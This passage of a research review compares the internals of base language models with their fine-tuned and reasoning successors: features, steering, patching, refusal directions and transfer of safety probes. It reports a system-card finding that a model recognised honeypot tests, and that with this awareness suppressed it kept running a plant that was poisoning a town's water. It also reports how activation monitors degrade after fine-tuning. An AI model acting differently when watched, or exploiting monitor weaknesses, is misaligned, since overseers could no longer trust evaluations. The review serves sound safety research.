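Steering with a single feature had more striking effects. One feature made a student model check its answer to "What is 5−1?" repeatedly, using coins, fingers and apples as examples. Another, apparently related to drawing conclusions, made it solve a number sequence briefly and without reconsidering. These are individual examples, and the paper doesn't measure how steering affected accuracy.

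Later work supports the general pattern more than the claim that such features are new. Shi and colleagues' SFT models were also trace-distilled and also had many features of their own, but both studies used the L1 penalty. Baek and Tegmark noticed that some of the features most specific to the base model were also active in reasoning. They concluded that these features only detect the word "wait", partly because steering with them didn't make the base model correct itself more often. Minder and colleagues' later work suggests that the crosscoder may instead have split shared features into pairs, which latent scaling could test.

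Baek and Tegmark also suggest that larger students develop more features of their own, since the 14B student differed from its base more than the 1.5B and 7B students did. But DeepSeek built the two smaller students from models already specialised in mathematics and the 14B student from a general one. That could explain the difference equally well. Jiralerspong and Bricken used the better BatchTopK method on a newer R1 student, but compared it with GPT-OSS-20B rather than its own base, so their results don't isolate what distillation changed.

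*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) objects that a list of separate features could miss how a reasoning model differs from its base, because the difference may lie in how the model coordinates several mechanisms over a long answer. The arithmetic features that Du and colleagues could remove but not usefully inject fit this objection. The paper proposes reconstructing the difference from interpretable parts and measuring how much of the reasoning model's performance they recover.

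### A laboratory's use of feature tracking

Anthropic tracked features across training for a 2025 safety assessment. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, which reports the model's pre-release tests, examines evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better than earlier models in "honeypots", scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. If it did so only because it recognised the tests, the improvement might not carry over to real use.

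Anthropic compared the model at different points in training and found that a feature for "fake or suspicious content" had become more active on honeypots. In one scenario, the model ran an industrial plant. It normally recognised the test and refused to take part, but when Anthropic inhibited the feature, the model went along with the scenario and kept maximising production even after learning that the plant was poisoning a town's water. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, a news report on the card, notes that suppressing such features increased misbehaviour in some cases but not all.

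Anthropic concluded that the growth of this feature probably helped reduce misbehaviour on honeypots during training. To see whether the features also mattered without intervention, it sampled 1,000 responses to 100 honeypot prompts from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention being tested, the activity of four such features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Awareness of tests therefore seems to explain a small part of the variation in behaviour between responses.

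The safety assessment still largely held, because in every experiment that inhibited these features, Anthropic found that the model behaved at least about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic also noted that the effect doesn't require strategic deception, since recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. But the results led Anthropic to call for more realistic tests and to recommend making internal audits a standard part of pre-release checks. In its card for the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested much more often than earlier models do, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

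## Causal tests: moving activations and directions between related models

When researchers move activations or directions from a base model into models trained from it, the results depend on what they move. A truthfulness direction from Llama-3.1-8B works about as well in the chat version as the chat version's own direction, while a refusal direction from the same base has little effect there. In one distilled reasoning model, a direction from its base model triggers a behaviour that the base model doesn't show.

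### Having a representation and using it

Suppose a base model and its reasoning descendant have identical activations at some layer on every prompt, and the second coordinate represents doubt about the last step. A later layer in the descendant adds that coordinate to the logit for "Wait", while no later layer in the base model uses it. At this layer, CKA and per-input cosine are both 1 and a probe for doubt works equally well on both models, but only the descendant reconsiders its answers. Adding 5 to the second coordinate in both models reveals the difference, because "Wait" becomes more likely only in the descendant.

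Steering adds a direction to a model's activations, while activation patching replaces an activation with a recorded one. The recorded activation can come from the same model on another prompt or, in cross-model patching, from a related model. If the receiving model then gives the expected answer, its later layers can use what the other model computed. Transferring either directions or activations requires the two models to share coordinates, as a base model and the models trained from it do.

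*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) separates three properties: whether a distinction can be decoded, whether it keeps the same direction, and whether the same computation produces it. In Qwen3-0.6B, probes fitted separately before and after GRPO told reasoning questions from factual ones with an AUC of 1.00 each time, but their directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.45. The vocabulary of the questions alone gave an AUC of 0.99, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the probes detected reasoning. Nabi did not test whether the same computation produced the distinction before and after GRPO.

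### The layers that change most

Similarity scores would be more useful for finding a mechanism if the layers that changed most also mattered most. To test whether this is the case, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models with up to 7 billion weights on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They measured change by how much each attention head's pattern shifted, where the pattern is how strongly the head draws on each earlier token.

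For importance they used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching each connection between two components without running every patch. The researchers remove the decisive information from a prompt, turning "a sometimes tedious film" into "a sometimes X film", and calculate how much this changes the signal that component $u$ sends to component $v$. They then multiply the change by the gradient of the model's score $L$, the correct answer's lead in logits over the best wrong answer:

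$$S_{u \to v} = \left| \, \mathbb{E}_x \left\langle \nabla_{a_v} L(x), \; \Delta a_v(x) \right\rangle \right|$$

Here $a_v$ is the input to $v$ and $\Delta a_v$ is the change in it. If the signal is a single number that changes by 0.5, and the score changes by 2 for each unit of signal, the estimated effect is 1.

The important connections were in a few layers, while the changes in attention were spread more evenly. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the layers with the most important connections. Actual patching supported the estimates, but the difference between top-ranked and random connections was not sharp. Corrupting the 400 top-ranked connections cut performance by 79–86%, while corrupting 400 random ones cut it by 44–67%.

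The mismatch arises because a layer that learned to recognise sentiment in pretraining can be essential to the fine-tuned model without having changed. Li and colleagues didn't study RL or chat training, so their result is mainly a reason not to assume that a new behaviour is located in a layer with low CKA.

### Patching facts from one model into another

Du and colleagues, in their 2025 comparison of base and post-trained models, used patching to find where a model processes simple facts. Their prompt gave four worked examples and then a false statement for the model to classify, such as "The city of Seattle is in France. This statement is:". They reran the prompt many times, each time replacing the activation at one layer and token with the activation from the matching true statement about Paris. If that activation carries the relevant fact, the answer should shift from "FALSE" towards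 "TRUE". They measured the shift using the logarithm of P(TRUE)/P(FALSE), which rises from −1.39 to 1.39 if the probability of "TRUE" goes from 20% to 80% and "FALSE" has all the remaining probability.

Averaging this over many statements gives a map with one value for every layer and token. The high values were at the city, the country and the last token. Across seven datasets, the maps for Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version correlated at 0.98 to 0.998. For an SFT model built on the same base, the lowest correlation was 0.979.

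Du and colleagues set every map value in the lower half of the range to zero and rounded the rest to steps of 0.1, which probably raised these correlations. Most positions in a prompt have little effect in any model, so much of the agreement may consist of matching zeros. At single positions, the base and Instruct maps differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The maps are good evidence that both models rely on the same tokens at roughly the same depth, but they don't show that the models represent the facts in the same way.

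Cross-model patching tests more directly whether post-training preserves the base model's representations. Activations from the base almost always worked when patched into the post-trained models, but patching in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the base's representations of facts usable and also develops new ones.

A toy example shows how this could happen. Suppose the base represents a true statement as (1, 0), and its later layers read only the first coordinate. The post-trained model represents the same statement as (0.3, 1), and its later layers read the sum of both coordinates. Moving the base's activation into the post-trained model gives a reading of 1, close to that model's usual 1.3. Moving the post-trained model's activation into the base gives a reading of 0.3, compared with the base's usual 1.

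But the same asymmetry could arise without any new representation. If post-training shrank the base's (1, 0) to (0.3, 0) and made the later layers four times as sensitive, patching from the base into the tuned model would produce a strong reading of 4, while patching from the tuned model into the base would still produce a weak 0.3. Rescaling the activations before patching would help separate the two explanations.

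### Truthfulness and refusal directions

Du and colleagues also steered the models with truthfulness directions to turn "FALSE" answers into "TRUE" and the reverse. They scored each direction by the fraction of the possible shift it produced. If P(TRUE) minus P(FALSE) is −0.8 before steering and 0.82 afterwards, the shift is 1.62 out of a possible 1.8, for a score of 0.9.

On six datasets, the base model's direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90 in the Instruct model, and the Instruct model's own direction scored between 0.62 and 0.88. The base model's direction was slightly better on five of the six. Results for Mistral-7B were similar, and probes for truthfulness also transferred well. But the models only had to give one-word verdicts on short factual statements, so the experiment doesn't show that the direction would work in other settings, such as on a misleading claim in a long answer.

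The refusal direction is the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones. To test whether it causes refusal, Du and colleagues added it while the models answered 100 harmless requests, and counted responses that began with phrases such as "I can't". A dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Source of the direction | Refusals by base | Refusals by SFT model | Refusals by Instruct model |
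|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Base | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| SFT model | – | 100% | 98% |
| Instruct model | – | – | 100% |

The base model's refusal direction made the SFT model refuse most harmless requests but had little effect on the Instruct model. Du and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the direction generally doesn't transfer to either model. That conclusion better fits their other test, in which neither model relied much on the base's direction to refuse harmful requests. A direction can be enough to cause a behaviour in a model that normally produces it through a different mechanism.

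The 98% is just as notable because a refusal direction from one model worked in another that a different developer had trained separately from the same base. The SFT model comes from the Tülu 3 project and the Instruct model comes from Meta, although Du and colleagues describe the SFT model as an intermediate stage.

The base's direction may work poorly because the base refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so the difference between its averages probably reflects the subject matter of those requests more than refusal. In earlier work by Kissane and colleagues, which Du and colleagues cite, refusal directions from chat models transferred to their bases. This is roughly the opposite of the pattern for factual knowledge, which moved easily from the base to its descendants but often failed to move back. An auditor can't assume that what works in the base will work in its successor, or the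 reverse.

Behaviour can also change while a component that seems responsible for it stays the same. Entropy neurons influence a model's confidence by scaling its logits without changing their order. Du and colleagues found largely the same entropy neurons in base and post-trained models, with similar properties, so something else must explain most of the difference in confidence.

### A backtracking direction from the base

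Reasoning models often abandon a line of thought and try another, typically after writing "Wait". *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) traced part of this behaviour in R1-Distill-Llama-8B to a direction in its base model, Llama-3.1-8B.

They collected 300 reasoning traces from the distilled model and had GPT-4o mark where the model backtracked. They then ran the same traces through both models and averaged the layer-10 activations from 13 to 8 tokens before each backtrack, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. They subtracted an overall average to get one direction for each model. The early position matters because a direction taken at "Wait" might represent only the word.

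When Ward and colleagues added the base model's direction to the distilled model, the distilled model wrote "wait" and "hmm" far more often, about as often as when they added its own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model's direction doesn't directly raise the logit of "wait", so it must act through later layers. Directions for other reasoning steps and random noise had less effect, though noise did increase backtracking somewhat.

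Distillation therefore seems to have attached a new behaviour to something the base model already represented, though it isn't clear what. The base was processing the distilled model's text, and the direction might represent a property of that text, such as an argument that is going badly. The direction is active across much of the text, including where no backtracking follows, and some backtracking happens without it. Ward and colleagues think it is one of several signals that trigger backtracking. They tested only this pair of models.

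Baek and Tegmark think some base-model features only detect the word "wait", partly because steering the base model with them didn't make it correct itself. The result weakens this reason, because Ward and colleagues' direction also fails to cause backtracking in the base model but does cause it in the distilled model. A feature that has no such effect in the base model may therefore still have a role in a model trained from it.

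Successful steering doesn't show that two directions are the same. The base model's direction and the distilled model's own have a cosine similarity of about 0.74, an angle of 42 degrees. At equal length, adding the base model's direction moves activations about 74% as far along the distilled model's direction as adding that direction itself. A researcher can make up the difference by adding more of the base model's direction, but can't make this adjustment with a probe that has a fixed threshold.

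### Steering a base with a reasoning model's timing

If a base model already has the parts of a reasoning process, a signal for when to use them might be enough to make it reason well. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* tests this with a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer and the reasoning model signals when to use each part.

At every token, both models predict what comes next. When they agree, the hybrid writes that token. When they disagree, a small SAE classifies the reasoning model's activation as one of 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result, and the hybrid adds a vector for that kind of step to the base's activation. The researchers had trained these vectors in the base, choosing the ones that best made it predict the reasoning model's next token at points of disagreement. A small network sets the strength of each push. The hybrid's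 score is the share of the accuracy gap that it closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

These are some of the results on MATH-500. The first three reasoning models share a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and the small differences in the base model's accuracy come from grading.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's accuracy | Recovery |
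|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL only | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Trace distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Trace distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1.2% |

Recovery averaged 76% for four RL-only models across three mathematics benchmarks. The paper gives 11% for SFT-distilled models, but that figure matches the published scores only if it includes QwQ-32B. The four distilled models alone average about 8%. The gap between RL-only and distilled models is also large when both are built on Qwen2.5-32B, so it doesn't depend on size or starting weights.

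Tests on two of the RL-only pairs showed that the choice of vector mattered. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two benchmarks. Adding the vector for a randomly chosen kind of step recovered 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. For the RL-only models, steering affected only about 5–12% of tokens.

The paper concludes that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms its base already has, while distillation also changes the mechanisms. The claim about RL is well supported for these models, although the hybrid gets more than timing from the reasoning model. It runs the full reasoning model at every token, and that model's predictions also shaped the vectors and how strongly each one is applied. The claim about distillation rests on a failure to recover performance, which the paper acknowledges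 could come from limits in how it trains the vectors. A dozen vectors may be unable to make a base model write in R1's style.

The very low recovery for R1-Distill-Llama-8B can be reconciled with the results of Ward and colleagues, who found the direction behind its backtracking in the same base model. They also found that the base doesn't respond to that direction. If distillation created the response, we wouldn't expect steering the base to reproduce it.

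### Whether reasoning training reorganises the whole process

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* that reasoning training globally reorganises how a model's activations develop as it generates an answer. This sounds like a larger change than learning when to use skills the model already had.

They recorded one activation per sentence, compressed it to a shorter vector $z_t$, and fitted a switching dynamical system. In this description the model is always in one of a few hidden states $s_t$, and each state has its own rule for the next activation:

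$$z_{t+1} = A_{s_t} z_t + b_{s_t} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad P(s_{t+1} = j \mid s_t = i) = T_{ij}$$

The matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ define the rule, $\varepsilon_t$ is noise, and $T_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. If a state has a 90% chance of continuing into the next sentence, it lasts ten sentences on average.

In all four pairs of models, moves between states were more structured after reasoning training. On a scale where 0 means that every next state is equally likely, the average was 0.39 to 0.55 in the base models and 0.58 to 0.61 in the reasoning models. The chance of staying in the same state changed less consistently. It rose from 0.70 to 0.82 in the Llama pair but was nearly the same in the 14B Qwen pair, at 0.78 and 0.77. On the GSM8K problems that both 14B models solved, however, Harrasse and colleagues found that the average stay in a state lengthened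 from 2.9 sentences to 8.7.

Each model's activations come from its own answers, which makes comparing them much harder. Models distilled from R1 write long traces with distinct stages, and a base model processing the same traces might pass through similar states. Restricting the comparison to correct answers doesn't solve this, because two correct answers can be very different texts.

Harrasse and colleagues also nudged the base models' activations towards the reasoning models' dynamics, and the base models then solved some problems they had consistently failed. This suggests the dynamics affect reasoning, but choosing problems the base model always fails favours the intervention, as it did in Shi and colleagues' feature experiments.

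The two views conflict less than they seem to. The four reasoning models that Harrasse and colleagues studied are three R1-Distill models and QwQ-32B. For those kinds of model, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* also argues that training changed the mechanisms. Harrasse and colleagues suggest on theoretical grounds that RL stabilises states already present in the base model, but they tested no RL-only model.

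Changed dynamics wouldn't show that an RL-only model had learned a new way of checking its work, because a model that has only learned when to check will also move between calculating and checking in a more orderly way. The findings would conflict only if an RL-only model passed through states that its base never enters, even when both process the same text.

### Refusal under three training methods

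Different training methods can also produce refusal through different internal mechanisms. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways. The first was ordinary SFT on safe responses. The second was reasoning-augmented SFT, on responses that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe. The third was ORPO, a preference method that trains on a preferred response while lowering the odds of a rejected one.

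Both kinds of SFT used the same 20,000 prompts, 4,000 of them from a safety dataset. ORPO needs pairs of responses, so Nguyen and colleagues used a different set of 11,179 prompts for it. The comparison between the two kinds of SFT is therefore better controlled than any comparison with ORPO.

In all three architectures, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. The SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than to the direction from reasoning-augmented SFT. In Llama and Qwen, the size of the direction relative to typical activations peaked between layers 22 and 30 after SFT and ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after reasoning-augmented SFT. Gemma was an exception for ORPO, where the direction became unusually large in late layers.

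Nguyen and colleagues then patched activations between harmful and harmless prompts to find the components that affect refusal. Each transformer layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. In Llama, an attention head that works against refusal had the dominant effect after SFT. An MLP in a late layer that promotes refusal had the dominant effect after reasoning-augmented SFT, while the effect was spread over several MLPs after ORPO. In Gemma, the effects after SFT and ORPO were broadly similar in size across all the components tested. In Qwen, the MLPs had the dominant effect after every training method.

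The paper concludes that training on safety reasoning creates a distinct kind of refusal circuit in all three models. The directions support this better than the circuits do, because the circuits are hard to see as one kind. After reasoning-augmented SFT, the most influential late MLP promotes refusal in Llama (effect 0.90) but suppresses it in Gemma (−0.44) and Qwen (−0.36).

Timing could also explain some of the difference. A model trained to reason before answering may not have computed whether to refuse by the end of the prompt, so activations recorded there could show a weaker or more gradual refusal signal even if the usual mechanism eventually produces the refusal. Measuring again after the reasoning would test this.

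Some of the component rankings are also unstable, so the broad differences between methods are more credible than the role attributed to any single component. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts for Gemma, the rankings had a correlation of 0.93 after reasoning-augmented SFT but only 0.39 after ORPO. For 18 of 256 harmless prompts, the Gemma ORPO model refused in one of two runs but not in the other.

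These results are compatible with the successful transfer from the Tülu model to Meta's, since a direction from one model can steer another even when the two models' own directions are only partly aligned. But they mean that a shared base and similar refusals are weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

### How much of a circuit survives RL and SFT

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL made a model forget less than SFT did. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) tested whether RL also preserves more of the original circuit, the set of components that carries out a particular task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then trained the resulting model further with a variant of GRPO.

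To find the circuit in each model, they paired chemistry prompts that differed in one respect, such as which option was correct. They then mixed each attention head's activation $a_h$ with its activation on the other prompt:

$$\tilde a_h = (1 - m_h)\, a_h + m_h\, a_h^{\text{other}}$$

Training adjusted mask values $m_h$ between 0 and 1 to make the model give the other prompt's answer, with a penalty for using many heads. The heads with masks near 1 form the circuit. The original model's circuit had 297 heads, about 52% of the total. The SFT model's circuit contained about 52% of those 297 heads, and the RL model's circuit contained about 68% of them.

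The circuits are so large that some of this overlap would occur by chance. A random set of heads the size of the SFT model's circuit, about 265 heads, would include 46% of the original circuit on average, and one the size of the RL model's would include 51%. The SFT model's overlap is only about 6 points above chance, and the RL model's is about 17 points above. Fitting the masks twice to the same model would probably not select exactly the same heads, so training probably doesn't account for all the missing heads.

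The result is harder to interpret because RL started from the SFT model, so it would have had to restore heads that SFT had removed from the circuit. Rojas Nunez and colleagues report that the RL model's overlap rose from 69.8% to 72.5% between two epochs, while the SFT model's fell from 63.5% to 59.0%. RL may have restored part of the circuit, but variation in the masks could also produce a rise of under 3 points. A separate RL run starting from the original model would make the comparison clearer.

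The RL model forgot less even though its outputs had a larger KL divergence from the original model's. This seems to conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that KL predicted forgetting very well. However, they measured KL on the new task, while Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the older tasks they used to test forgetting. The studies also trained their RL models from different starting points.

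Neither SFT nor RL concentrated its changes on the heads that mattered most to the original model. The correlation between a head's importance and the change in its mask was −0.125 for SFT and 0.022 for RL. Li and colleagues also found a weak link between change and importance across layers.

Li and colleagues also tested whether changes to shared components cause forgetting. Fine-tuning their models on one task tended to reduce performance on another task more when the two tasks shared more components. When they froze the shared components and trained only the others, the model kept more of its performance on the second task. Some performance was still lost, which suggests that changes elsewhere also contribute to forgetting.

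## Whether a safety probe keeps working on a related model

In all four model families that Tsatsos tested, a probe trained on the base model to detect harmful requests ranked requests about as well on the distilled and chat versions as on the base model. An auditor with a working Llama-3.1-8B probe could therefore have reused it instead of training a new one. But the probe raised more false alarms after distillation if its threshold was left unchanged, and probes for other properties often fail after much lighter fine-tuning.

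### Four base models and their successors

Tsatsos trained probes on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, then applied each probe unchanged to two models built from the same base, the R1-Distill model and the developer's chat model. The training prompts came from XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that use the same alarming words, like the earlier questions about killing a person and killing a Python process. Each probe was a logistic regression on one layer's residual stream, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt.

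Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, each combining one or two types of safe request with their unsafe counterparts. For each group, Tsatsos trained a probe on the other seven and tested it on that group, so the probe could not succeed by recognising a type of prompt from its training data. The score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, where 0.5 is chance.

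| Base model | Successor | Base probe on base | Base probe on successor | Successor's own probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | R1-Distill | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
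| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

Moving the probe to a successor model changed its AUC by between −0.011 and +0.027. The reported intervals for these changes are too narrow, because any two of the eight rounds shared most of their training prompts. The interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B already includes an AUC loss of 0.045.

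A second test used prompts written by other people. Tsatsos took 1,319 benign requests that sound harmful and 655 toxic requests from OR-Bench, and added 500 ordinary instructions. The probes' AUC for separating the benign OR-Bench requests from the toxic ones changed by between −0.015 and +0.053 on the successors.

A probe might only be detecting suspicious words, so Tsatsos also trained classifiers on the prompt text alone. The best of them scored 0.728 on XSTest, well below every probe. On OR-Bench it scored 0.640, while the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840 on their own base models. The Llama-3.1-8B probe had the lowest of those scores, so its successful transfer on OR-Bench preserved little information beyond what the prompt text alone provides.

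Tsatsos also tested models trained by RL alone from three of these bases and from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base's, and the probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe keeps working after a model changes.

### What a 35-degree rotation costs

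The last column of the table gives the angle between the two models' safety directions, where a model's safety direction is its mean activation on unsafe prompts minus its mean on safe ones. An angle of 35 degrees sounds serious for a probe with fixed weights. To see what it should cost, suppose that the probe's scores for safe and unsafe prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, with their centres $d'$ widths apart. Then

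$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model's own probe has an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to $d' = 2.09$. If the two classes form round clouds of equal size and the probe is off by an angle $\theta$, it measures only a share $\cos\theta$ of the distance between them. The cosine of 35.1° is 0.818, which leaves $d' = 1.71$ and an AUC of 0.886. The transferred probe reached 0.897.

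A rotation of 35 degrees should leave the base probe's AUC only 0.044 below that of a freshly trained probe, because AUC changes slowly when the classes are already well separated. The base probe may even do as well on the successor as it did on the base. Suppose the base's two clouds have a spread of 1 and their centres differ by (2, 0), and the probe uses only the first coordinate. In the successor the centres differ by (2, 1.4), so the safety direction has rotated by 35 degrees. All the movement is perpendicular to the probe's weights, so its scores stay the same and its AUC remains 0.92. A new probe that used both coordinates would reach 0.96. The table shows signs of this improvement, since every successor's own probe did better than the base probe did on the base.

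Real activations spread more widely in some directions than in others, which can also help the old probe. If each class in the example spread three times as widely along the second coordinate, a new probe could hardly use that coordinate, and the old one would keep 97% of the available separation instead of 82%. On the distilled models, Tsatsos found that the transferred probes kept 88–98% of the separation, compared with the 82–86% predicted from the angles alone. However, this pattern is based on four averages, the difference for Llama is well within the error, and the chat models showed no consistent pattern.

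Tsatsos built 38 other directions in the same way, from labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation rotated them by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

A plain angle is a poor guide partly because it counts every dimension equally. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared probes by a cosine that weights each direction by how much the test activations vary along it:

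$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probes' weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. If two probes differ only along directions in which activations barely vary, they give nearly identical scores, and this cosine is close to 1. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, this cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one kind of true and false statement worked on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ying and colleagues compared probes within one model, but the same correction should help when comparing probes from related models. In Tsatsos's study, the base probe and the distilled model's own probe performed similarly, even though the ordinary cosine between their weights was only 0.67 to 0.77.

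### Rankings survive better than thresholds

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but a filter's decisions also depend on a threshold. Suppose a probe scores two safe prompts −2 and −1 and two unsafe prompts 1 and 2, and flags anything above zero. If fine-tuning adds 1.5 to every score, the unsafe prompts still score higher than the safe ones, so the AUC is still 1, but the probe now flags one of the two safe prompts.

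Something like this may have happened in the distilled models. At their default thresholds, the base models' probes flagged 29–42% of the OR-Bench requests that sound harmful but are benign, and the same probes flagged 38–68% of them in the distilled models. Tsatsos found few false alarms on ordinary instructions in the base models (3% at most), so the false alarms come mainly from benign requests on sensitive topics, which a safety filter will often receive.

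Thresholds also did not transfer between datasets within a single base model. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, it caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. An auditor therefore has to choose a new threshold for each successor and each kind of text, which requires some of the labelling that reusing the probe was meant to avoid.

Even a well-calibrated probe would show only that a model's activations carry information about harm. Tsatsos based the labels on what a well-behaved model should refuse and didn't measure what any of the models did. A model can carry information without acting on it. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave the small model Pythia-1.4B prompts that assigned a task to each of six names, then asked for one name's task. At the end of pretraining, the model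 answered wrongly in 272 of 400 trials, but a probe identified the right task in 225 of those 272. Similarly, Ying and colleagues found one direction that separated true from false in every domain they tested, but steering with it made the model's answers slightly worse.

### Probes that fail after light fine-tuning

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports much worse results than Tsatsos, even though the changes to the models were much smaller. Duan trained probes on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, and then updated the models. Some updates used quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small matrices that are added to its weights, or QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model.

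Quantization had little effect. LoRA lowered the AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases and QLoRA in 54%, where a case is one combination of model, probe, update, layer and random seed. The damage depended heavily on what the probe detected. The table covers all updates, including quantization.

| What the probe detects | Median AUC before | Cases losing 0.05 or more | Cases ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
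| Personal information | 0.848 | 57% | 28% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 36% | 4% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21% | 4% |
| Unsafe requests in XSTest | 0.993 | 8% | 0% |

The probe that held up best used XSTest, the same prompts as Tsatsos's. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, and Tsatsos's result is weak evidence about probes trained on other data, even other harmful requests. The choice of layer is less likely to explain the difference between the studies. Duan tested six fixed layers while Tsatsos picked one that worked well, but when Tsatsos tried a simpler probe at every layer, the worst loss was only 0.030.

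Duan suggests that the representation of personal information is fragile because personal information is a narrow property that may lie along low-variance directions, which fine-tuning can easily shift. Some of the fine-tuning also trained the models to rewrite text containing personal information, so it probably changed the representation the probe relied on.

AUC again understated the practical damage. The harmful-request probe lost a median of only 0.024 AUC, but with false alarms limited to 1% of harmless prompts, the share of harmful prompts it caught fell by 10 percentage points.

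In most of these failures, the updated model still represented the information the probe needed. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The auditor, who needs access to both the old and new models, runs the same prompts through them, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and gives the frozen probe the mapped activations. In a targeted test, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it, under a lenient criterion that required recovering only half the lost AUC. However, the personal-information probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

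A rotation doesn't always repair a probe. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probe performance fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Undoing a rotation corrected only about half of the drift, and the rest required a map that also changed lengths and angles.

The little evidence about reasoning RL suggests that Tsatsos's barely changed models are not representative. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed the public checkpoints of an Olmo 3 model trained with RL on programming problems, starting from the base model. They used a probe that identifies which task belongs to which name. The frozen base probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Roughly half the loss came from a mismatch between the old probe and the new activations. The other half remained after refitting, so the information had become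 harder to read linearly. The probe did not test a safety property, but the result shows that RL alone can make a frozen probe less accurate.

### Probes for truth, deception and reward hacking

Probes for the truth of simple statements carry over well from a base model to its chat version. In their 2025 comparison, Du and colleagues tested a probe from base Mistral-7B on the chat model, using four sets of statements. It scored between 0.2 points lower and 4.7 points higher than the chat model's own probe.

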